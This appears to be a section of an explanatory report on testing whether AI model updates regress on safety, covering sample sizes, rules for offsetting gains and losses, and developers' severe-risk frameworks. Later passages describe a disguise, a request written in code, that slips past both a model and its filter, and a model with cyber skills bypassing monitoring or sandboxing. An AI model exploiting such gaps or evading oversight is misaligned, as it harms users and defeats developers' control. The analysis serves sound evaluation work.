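Twenty categories therefore take 1.5 million prompts, or 75,000 each, and both models answer every prompt. When the tolerance is 2 points, an unchanged model has a gap of 2 points. With a tolerance of half a point, the gap is a quarter as wide and n is 16 times as large, about 1.2 million prompts per category. The number of categories affects n much less. Testing only one category at the 2-point tolerance would still take about 45,000 prompts.

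These figures are so high because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality. This bound depends only on the range of the results, so it has to hold even in the worst case, where the two models often disagree in both directions. In practice, versions of the same model usually get the same verdict on most prompts, and a test that accounts for this needs far less data.

Suppose the 20 categories and the 2-point gap stay the same, and each model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts. If the developer tests the models on separate sets of prompts, it needs about 3,700 prompts per model in each category, by a standard approximation. If both models answer the same prompts and the safety verdicts on their answers differ for only 3% of them, about 1,200 prompts per category are enough. Pairing helps because hard prompts tend to be hard for both models, so their difficulty cancels out when the developer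 compares the results. Zhang and colleagues constructed a case in which pairing reduced the variance 201-fold, though they designed it to show the effect.

Even with pairing and the sharper test, a tolerance of half a point requires about 19,000 prompts per category. The approximation is also less reliable when the models differ on only a few prompts, so an exact test is better in that case.

All these calculations assume independent prompts. Rewordings of one question are not independent, and neither are messages from the same simulated conversation. If a test has 100 conversations of ten messages each, and results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the 1,000 messages provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

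Zhang and colleagues also tried their procedure on real data, using small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. They treated the ten digits as categories, with a tolerance of 3 points, and made ten attempts to certify a new version. All ten failed, so the old network stayed each time. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test images. With 36 images, the Hoeffding bound required a measured gain of almost 38 points, which was impossible because the old network was already right more than 90% of the time. Just shrinking the margin of error to 3 points would have taken about 6,700 images per digit. The runs confirm that the procedure keeps the old model when data are short, but they include no case in which it approved a useful update.

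Regressions in rare harms are even harder to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a harm rate has halved from 1% to 0.5%. The eight published test suites that Kaur examined had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that change. By the same arithmetic, they would often miss a doubling from 0.5% to 1%.

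Kaur also considers how much a test with no failures can prove. Suppose the true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. Then 138 prompts without a failure halve the odds that it is 1%. If the higher rate is instead below about 1.4 in 100,000, and the lower rate is still half of it, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. For harms that rare, using a larger set of ordinary prompts is not a practical way to show that an update is no worse.

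Skilled testers can do better if their attacks separate dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from prompts that elicit harm once in 1,000 answers would take about 4,400 prompts. A campaign that succeeds against nearly every model, safe or dangerous, provides almost no evidence of whether a model is dangerous. This matters for the worst hazards, such as biological weapons, where supporters of the per-hazard rule most want assurance.

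### Testing many candidates on the same prompts

A developer usually trains many versions of a model and picks one. If it picks the version that did best on the release test, it tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the tolerance, each with at most a 5% chance of passing by itself. When the developer could release any candidate that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error by 100, the number of candidates, reduced this to 3.0%.

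A less demanding solution is to compare the candidates on one set of prompts, choose one, and test it once on a set that nobody used in choosing it. Alternatively, the developer can test the candidates in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure. If the developer retrains a model that failed, the new version needs new prompts or a plan for repeated testing made beforehand. Otherwise the developer could keep adjusting the model until it passed by chance.

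The problem also carries over from one release to the next. If a test set helped decide which model to release in March, a June model built from that one is not independent of the set either. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) works out the correction for a developer that keeps using one set. With four candidates per release and the option of keeping the old model, the developer has to divide the permitted error by 5 at the first release, 25 at the second and 125 at the third, in addition to sharing the error between releases. These divisions are unnecessary if the developer uses fresh prompts for each release.

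Checking results too often causes a similar problem. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, a tester recalculated an ordinary confidence bound after every five samples and stopped as soon as it looked good enough. A test with a nominal error of 5% then wrongly passed 33% of the updates. Usama and Qadir's method and Balachandran's both use sequential tests that allow for continuous checking.

*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) describes a way to limit selection bias when a developer has no fresh data. The method splits the existing data into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a fixed minimum. Sunaryono counted an accepted update as a "false improvement" if it did no better than the old model on data held out from the start. Under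 a rule that accepted every measured gain, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the task collection. With BRIDGE, the share was at most 1.7%.

Among updates that seemed to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that seemed to gain more than 2 points. Using small gains to offset a loss is therefore risky. But Sunaryono's tasks were mostly predictions from tables of data, including clinical records, and BRIDGE tests one overall measure, so it doesn't check whether any category got worse. It also requires an improvement, whereas a non-inferiority test requires only that the loss be small.

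### Checking only where the models differ

Balachandran reduces the work of testing by starting with the prompts on which two models give different answers. An identical answer is equally right or wrong for both models, so it cannot contribute to the difference between their scores. If the models disagree on 0.4% of prompts, the new one can be at most 0.4 percentage points worse, whatever the correct answers are. If the tolerance is half a point, testers can show that the new model is within it by running enough unlabelled prompts, without judging any answers.

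When the models disagree more often, people judge a random sample of the prompts on which the models differ. Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 tests on 785 pairs of old and new models. In the main experiments, 56% of the tests of harmless updates needed no human judgements. The rest needed a median of 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when people judged every sampled prompt.

Nobody may select an answer for judging because its outcome already looked bad, for example after a user complained. Doing so biases the sample and invalidates the guarantee.

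The method suits models that choose from a list of options. Two chatbots almost never give identically worded answers, so nearly every prompt would count as a disagreement. A developer could instead use an automatic grader to mark both answers and have people check only the prompts where the two grades differ. That would save work, but Balachandran's guarantees don't cover graded conversations. If the grader passed a safe answer from the old model and wrongly passed a dangerous one from the new model, nobody would check either answer.

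Usama and Qadir ask instead whether an update changed only what the developer meant to change. Before training, the developer declares a region of inputs where behaviour may change, which they call a declared change envelope, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that the region cannot be redrawn later. Any changed decision outside the region counts as leakage. Measuring leakage requires only the decisions of the old and updated models, not the correct answers.

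In their experiments, training a model on one subject also changed many of its answers on others. After medical training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions and 9.9% of its answers to everything else. Its accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its non-medical answers switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A test of average scores would have shown only the small improvement.

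Training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on ordinary prompts reduced leakage enough for many updates to pass at a 5% limit. The checks took between a few hundred and a few thousand prompts. In safety testing, a developer that retrains a model to handle gore better could declare gore as the region and check that its decisions about self-harm had hardly changed. This would complement a per-hazard test rather than replace it, because leakage includes improvements and doesn't measure how serious a change is.

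The method did not work for open-ended chat. When Usama and Qadir reran an unchanged model with its prompts grouped differently for processing, the substance of 11% to 21% of its replies changed. A 5% limit is meaningless when a model differs from itself by more than that, and no update passed. None of the 2026 methods has yet certified a chatbot update on any hazard in open conversation, including self-harm.

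### How large a tolerance should be

A non-inferiority test already allows for chance through the standard error, so the tolerance is a real loss that the developer is prepared to accept. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to choose the tolerance before they see the test results, based on what a loss of that size would mean in use. A developer that runs a small test, finds a margin of error of 3 points and then sets the tolerance at 3 points is basing the acceptable amount of harm on its testing budget.

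A one-point tolerance allows a larger relative increase in failures when the old failure rate is low. If the old model fails 2% of self-harm prompts, the tolerance allows 50% more failures, compared with 5% more if it fails 20%. Setting the tolerance as a share of the old failure rate avoids this, but for a category with very few failures it becomes too small to test. A developer also has to estimate how much extra harm to users a one-point increase on its hard test prompts represents.

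If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, a non-inferiority test with zero tolerance passes it at most 5% of the time, however many prompts the developer uses. To pass reliably, the new model has to be safer in every category. A developer that says its model is no less safe but declines to give weights has to meet this standard to support its claim statistically, because the claim implies zero tolerance.

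### Small losses add up

A developer that compares each release only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline. If the rate of unsafe answers about self-harm rises by half a percentage point at each of 12 releases, it goes from 5% to 11%, although no release exceeds a half-point tolerance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this decline bio-creep, a term from drug development. In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred when the approval policy had no guaranteed error rate. Two policies with such guarantees controlled it while still approving most useful changes.

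The risk of a wrong approval also accumulates. If a developer tests 12 harmful updates at the 5% level, there is up to a 46% chance that at least one gets through. Balachandran proposes dividing a total error rate of, say, 5% across all releases, with progressively smaller shares for later ones. This limits the chance of approving any update that breaks its tolerance. However, regressions from 12 updates that each stay just within tolerance can still add up, so the total regression allowed across updates needs a limit too.

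Zhang and colleagues mention several ways to limit losses that build up across releases. One is a cumulative budget, under which a half-point loss at one release reduces the loss allowed at the next. Another is to compare all later releases with the same fixed reference model. The total loss relative to that reference can then never exceed one tolerance, however many releases there are. But the reference becomes too easy to beat as models improve. If it scores 84% and later models reach 97%, a new model can fall back to 84% and still pass.

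Another option is to compare each release with the best result so far, so that every improvement becomes part of the standard. The table applies each reference to GPT-5.6 Sol, taking OpenAI's measured scores at face value.

| Sol compared with | Self-harm, simulated conversations | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| Its predecessor, the June update | −6.6 points | −1.7 points |
| A fixed reference, the original GPT-5.5 Instant | +6.2 points | +9.3 points |
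| The best version of GPT-5.5 Instant so far | −6.6 points (June) | −6.9 points (May) |

With a tolerance of 2 points, Sol passes the test for sexual content involving minors when compared with its predecessor or the fixed reference, but fails when compared with the best version. On self-harm, it passes only when compared with the fixed reference.

The best result so far is a demanding standard, partly because it is likely to include some luck. If 12 equally safe models are each scored with a standard error of one point, the highest score is on average 1.6 points above their true level. A thirteenth model that is just as safe would then seem 1.6 points worse on average. The developer can remove this bias by keeping the best earlier model and retesting it alongside the new one on fresh prompts.

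Even with fresh prompts, the best results in different categories may come from different models. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant was the best on sexual content involving minors and the June version was the best on self-harm, so a new model would have to match a combination that no earlier model achieved. The June update would have failed because it lost 5.2 points on sexual content involving minors, even though it gained 11.5 on self-harm.

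That strictness may be worthwhile for a few grave hazards. For the others, a developer could keep a fixed reference and raise it only when a fresh test confirms a clear improvement, which protects gains that are probably real without locking in results that may be due to luck.

### Testing the total instead

Global equivalence needs only one non-inferiority test, on the weighted total. Chance errors in different categories partly cancel, so the total is much easier to measure than its parts. If there are 20 equally weighted categories, verdicts differ on 3% of prompts, and the allowed gap is 2 points, a good model has an 80% chance of passing with about 460 paired prompts in total. The per-hazard rule needs nearly 24,000 for the same chance, roughly 50 times as many.

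The 460 prompts include only 23 per category, too few to detect anything but a very large drop in one of them. If the tolerance on the average is 2 points, one category can lose almost 40 points while the other 19 stay the same, and the average will still be within tolerance.

The saving also shrinks when the weights are very unequal. If help with biological weapons carries 90% of the weight, the total is only about as certain as the result for biological weapons, and most of the prompts have to test that category. If unsafe answers in that category are extremely rare, Kaur's limit applies to the total as well.

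A developer that has the resources to run the per-hazard test can also test the total with little extra work. Zhang and colleagues recommend this if total safety must not fall, because a per-hazard rule with positive tolerances does not guarantee that. The added test needs no statistical correction either, because the model must pass it as well as all the others.

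## Rules that allow some offsetting

Several rules between global equivalence and per-hazard non-regression let some gains make up for some losses. The same update can pass one of these rules and fail another. The figures below are invented and give the share of unsafe answers.

| Hazard category | Predecessor | New model | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 1% | 1% | 0 |
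| Self-harm | 4% | 5% | +1 |
| Hate | 8% | 4% | −4 |
| Gore | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Average, equal weights | 5.75% | 5.5% | −0.25 |

The new model passes global equivalence with equal weights. With a tolerance of half a point, it fails the per-hazard rule on self-harm and gore. Four intermediate rules give the following verdicts.

| Rule | What the developer fixes beforehand | The new model passes if | Verdict here |
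|---|---|---|---|
| Protected categories | A list of protected categories with their tolerances, and weights for the rest | No protected category gets worse by more than its tolerance, and the weighted total of the rest does not rise | Passes if only biological weapons are on the list, fails if self-harm is too |
| Ceilings | A maximum risk for each category (here 2%, 6%, 15% and 15%), and weights | Every category is at or below its maximum, and the weighted total does not rise | Passes |
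| Cap on losses | The largest loss that gains may offset (here 1.5 points), and weights | No category loses more than the cap, and the weighted total does not rise | Fails on gore |
| Priority order | A ranking of the categories (here the order of the table), and a margin within which two results count as equal | The new model is better in the highest-ranked category where the two models differ, or they differ in none | Fails on self-harm |

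### Protected categories

The arguments against offsetting are much stronger for some hazards than for others. A developer can therefore forbid regression on the few hazards whose victims gain nothing from the model or whose worst outcome is irreversible, and allow offsetting among the rest. This also reduces testing, since only those few hazards need enough prompts to be judged separately.

The weakness is that a hazard left off the list is not protected individually. With only biological weapons on the list, the new model would still have passed if self-harm had risen by two points instead of one, because the fall in hate would have offset the rise.

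The developer also has to decide whether gains in a protected category count towards the total. Suppose one point on biological weapons weighs as much as 20 points on hate. If the gains count, a half-point improvement on biological weapons offsets a ten-point rise in hate. The version in the table prevents this by leaving protected categories out of the total.

### Ceilings and caps

A ceiling limits the risk in a category, however many releases add to it. The Swiss railways, for example, limit the yearly risk to a driver or passenger. But like a pass mark, a ceiling does not stop the risk from rising in a category that is far below it.

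A ceiling can also keep a worse model in service. If the predecessor gives unsafe answers to 9% of self-harm prompts and the new model to 7%, the new model breaks a 6% ceiling even though it is safer. The developer can avoid this by allowing a rate above the ceiling as long as it is lower than the predecessor's. The developer also needs to reset the ceilings whenever the test changes, because a model that gives unsafe answers to 6% of hard prompts is much safer than one that does so on 6% of easy prompts.

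A cap limits the size of the loss on any one hazard. It combines a per-hazard tolerance with a test of the total, so gains elsewhere must offset any loss within the cap. The nuclear limits on combined changes have a similar purpose, and OpenAI's promised limit on further loss of monitoring would be a cap if it specified an amount. Like a tolerance, a cap lets losses add up over several releases unless the developer compares each release with a fixed reference.

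Another version caps the credit for each gain, so that one large improvement can't offset many losses. GPT-5.6 Sol's average over OpenAI's 21 tests rose only because of two large gains. If each test's gain were capped at five points, the average would have fallen by about 0.9 points. Sol passes only if the cap is at least 14.4 points. Unlike a cap on losses, this version still allows a very large loss if enough small gains offset it.

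### A strict order of priority

A priority order ranks self-harm above gore without requiring anyone to decide how much worse it is. But it also lets a tiny gain in the top category outweigh any loss below it. If biological weapons ranked first, a new model that scored a hundredth of a point better in that category could pass with three times as many failures on self-harm.

With no margin for ties, chance settles most comparisons. Two models that are equally safe on biological weapons will rarely get exactly the same score on a large test, so the one that scores higher by chance wins, and the other categories hardly matter. A margin solves this problem but creates another. Suppose results within one point count as equal, and biological weapons rank above self-harm.

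| Model | Unsafe answers on biological weapons | Unsafe answers on self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 9% |
| Second | 2.8% | 7% |
| Third | 3.6% | 5% |

The second model ties with the first on weapons and beats it on self-harm, so it passes. The third passes against the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third by 1.6 points on weapons, so it could pass against the third. A developer could therefore cycle through the three models indefinitely, with every update approved.

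### A range of weights

People who can't agree on exact weights can often agree on limits. Someone may not know whether self-harm should count twice or three times as much as hate, but may be sure that it should count between one and five times as much. Under the range-of-weights rule, the new model passes only if total risk does not rise for any weights within the agreed limits.

Let dᵢ be the change in category i in points of safety, so that a positive number is an improvement, and let W be the set of agreed weightings. The new model passes if

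Σ wᵢdᵢ ≥ 0 for every weighting w in W

If W contains a single weighting, this rule is global equivalence. If W contains all non-negative weightings, the rule is per-hazard non-regression with zero tolerance, as proved earlier. Adding weightings to W can make the rule stricter but never looser.

Suppose there are three categories, A, B and C, whose weights must each be between 0.2 and 0.5 and add up to 1. In the worst case, every category gets its minimum of 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 goes first to the category with the worst change, until its weight reaches 0.5, and then to the next worst. If A has the worst change and C the next worst, A gets 0.5, C gets 0.3 and B stays at 0.2.

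| Changes in A, B and C | Equal weights | Worst case in the range | Range rule | Per-hazard rule, zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, +3, +2 | +0.33 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| −1, +3, +2 | +1.33 | 0.5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = +0.7 | Passes | Fails |

With the same gains on B and C, A could lose five points under equal weights, 2.4 under the range, and none under the per-hazard rule.

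Other weights within the range make the first update's total positive. With 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, it is +1.3. Whether the update is safer overall therefore depends on which of the permitted weightings one prefers, and in such cases the rule keeps the old model. If the old model were instead proposed as a replacement for the new one, it would also fail, as it would under the per-hazard rule, because its worst case would be −1.3.

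A developer only has to check the weightings at the corners of the allowed range, because the total changes in proportion to each weight and so is always lowest at a corner. Here there are six corners, one for each way of assigning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three categories. A developer using statistical tests has to show that the total is acceptable at every corner. As with the per-hazard rule, this needs no correction for the number of tests.

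The developer can also take the range from a panel of experts. If five experts each propose weights, W can consist of those five weightings and every mixture of them. A new model then passes exactly when it passes under all five, because the total for a mixture is a weighted average of the experts' totals. This gives every expert a veto, so one expert with unusual weights can block an update that passes under the other four weightings.

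Under equal weights, GPT-5.6 Sol gains an average of 0.14 points across its 21 tests. If each test may instead count between half and twice as much, the result ranges from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.9. Sol then fails because some of the allowed weights produce a loss.

The rule works badly when the range of weights is chosen dishonestly or carelessly. A developer could choose a narrow range around weights that favour its model, and the rule would then look more cautious than global equivalence while being almost the same. A very wide range blocks nearly every update that makes the model less safe in some respect. As with exact weights, the developer also has to fix the scale in advance.

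### A weaker model behind a better filter

All the trades so far are between hazards. A developer can also make up for a loss within one hazard, by putting a worse model behind a better system-level safeguard. Suppose the old model gives unsafe answers to 3% of self-harm prompts and runs without a filter. The new one gives unsafe answers to 9%, but a new filter stops 80% of them. The share that reaches users is

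9% × (1 − 0.8) = 1.8%

Self-harm has become safer for users, at least on these prompts. If every user is behind the filter, and the developer measured the 80% on the new model's own failures, this is no regression at all. (The old model behind the new filter would have done better still, at 0.6%.)

Blocking an unsafe answer is also sometimes worse than giving a safe one. Little is lost when a filter removes a gory description, but when it cuts off a reply to a suicidal user, the user still needs the supportive answer that a better model would have given. A test that counts only unsafe answers would score the blocked reply as a success.

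#### Users without the filter

Businesses that build on the model directly may not get the filter, and some users are deliberately exempt from it. In the example, anyone who uses the new model without the filter gets three times as many unsafe answers as before. The average over all use still improves unless more than a sixth of prompts bypass the filter. Relying on that average means offsetting some people's losses with other people's gains within one category, so the objection about who bears the loss applies in full.

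Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, uses both filters and access controls to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. Trusted users may be exempt from the filters. Under a 2024 plan for such exemptions, recorded in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic would vet a partner's trustworthiness and the purpose of the work, and the vetting would serve as a "compensating control" for relaxed safeguards. That may be a sound trade for a known laboratory, but it shouldn't be counted as protection for anyone the developer hasn't vetted.

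#### One flaw that defeats both layers

Multiplying the two rates, as above, assumes that the filter is as good at catching the model's new failures as its ordinary ones. Suppose a third of the new model's failures come from one disguise, such as a request written in code, and the filter misses that disguise every time. It still stops 80% of the other failures. The share of unsafe answers that gets through is then

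3% + 6% × (1 − 0.8) = 4.2%

which is worse than the old model's 3%. An attacker who learns the disguise will use it every time, and against that attacker the filter is useless.

OpenAI tries to limit this problem in biology. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to refuse dangerous requests separately from training its classifiers (the automatic detectors used in filters and monitoring) to "decorrelate" the safeguards. It also published refusal scores for the models alone, so readers can see when a model refuses less reliably, even if the filters would make up for it. On the severe biology prompts, the August version of Luna gave safe answers 93.7% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI described both August models as on par with its earlier GPT-5.6 release.

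Separate training makes a shared flaw less likely but can't rule one out, since both layers may learn from similar examples of misuse. Evaluators can check directly by attacking the complete product and its complete predecessor, then comparing how many attacks get through each. They still need results for each layer, because tests of the complete product cover only the attacks that somebody thought of.

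Some flaws could defeat safeguards against several hazards at once. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, warns that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass the company's monitoring or its sandboxing, which isolates a model to limit what it can reach. Such a model could undermine OpenAI's ability to track and reduce all the other risks, so a developer that relies on filters for several hazards should be especially wary of accepting less safety on cyberattacks.

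After a security incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI rebuilt parts of its research network so that one compromised component would not be enough to open a route to the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described layered protection at every stage from training to public release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

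The frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for severe risks contain parts of these intermediate rules. OpenAI's comes closest to setting a ceiling in each category. Version 2, from April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three capabilities separately: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

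Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. It must make that judgement for each capability, and nothing in the text allows it to offset a higher cyber risk with a lower biological risk. The criteria for tracking a capability also require that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is similar to an argument for protected categories.

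A model may cross a capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough, so the framework relies on the trade between model and system described above. It limits the risk that remains after safeguards but gives no figure for that limit. For Critical cyber capability, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, after the security incident and early evidence that Astra might be at that level, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and set out stronger safeguards.

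OpenAI's framework also does not compare a new model with its predecessor. A new model could pose more biological risk than the old one and still pass if OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group, found the remaining risk low enough. OpenAI may relax the safeguards for one capability if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

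Some offsetting also happens within a category. For the August release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned three tests of whether the models had reached the Critical level in biology. Sol scored below the threshold on two, so OpenAI skipped the third, because under its "majority rule" the result could not change the outcome. The rule therefore lets two results below the threshold offset one above it. However, the framework also allows for judgement based on all the evidence, so a very high score can still count.

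A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in California and the EU and starts at a lower level of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. It sets separate tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further safeguards. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet, and OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better protection against it than testing the model before release. Protection against manipulation therefore relies mostly on the system around the model.

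### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under the current version of its policy, 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months that assesses the remaining risk from each threat, such as help with biological weapons or sabotage by a misaligned model. The report then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, gives misalignment in high-stakes settings its own chapter and risk assessment.

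This last step allows more than global equivalence does, because benefits unrelated to safety may count against a risk. Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a ceiling, because it committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now recommends strict standards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them on its own in all circumstances.

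Anthropic's one remaining non-regression promise covers chemical and biological weapons of known types. The company commits to keeping "equally or more robust" protections over time, with filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers. This is a per-hazard rule with a fixed reference, but it applies to the safeguards. If a new model were much better at designing weapons, the risk could rise even if the filters stayed as strong as before.

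### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk without further mitigations. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added tracked levels below some of its red lines, including those for weapons and misalignment. The new version also raised the security standard for misuse risks to better protect against insiders and well-funded criminals or other non-state groups.

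Google applies the levels one domain at a time. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons and cybersecurity separately, and another chapter describes the safeguards that operate while the model is answering. Whether a domain passes depends heavily on Google's own judgement. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises this reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

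### Ordinary content harms

All three companies therefore judge severe risks separately, at least as a first step. Their frameworks contain much less about hate, gore or unsafe answers on self-harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves harms below its threshold to the company's wider safety work. Anthropic's policy refers to its Usage Policy and its research on social effects, and Google DeepMind intends its framework to complement Google's other safety practices. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's document sets a tolerance for these harms or assigns them relative weights.

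OpenAI does apply some standard to them. It wrote in its report on the August release that it tests the model without safeguards to ensure that the model's own behaviour "meets our safety bar". OpenAI does not say in the report what the bar is, or whether it is a minimum score or a comparison with the predecessor. If it is a minimum score, OpenAI released Sol with a score of 76.5% for gore, so the bar for gore can be no higher than that unless OpenAI waived it.
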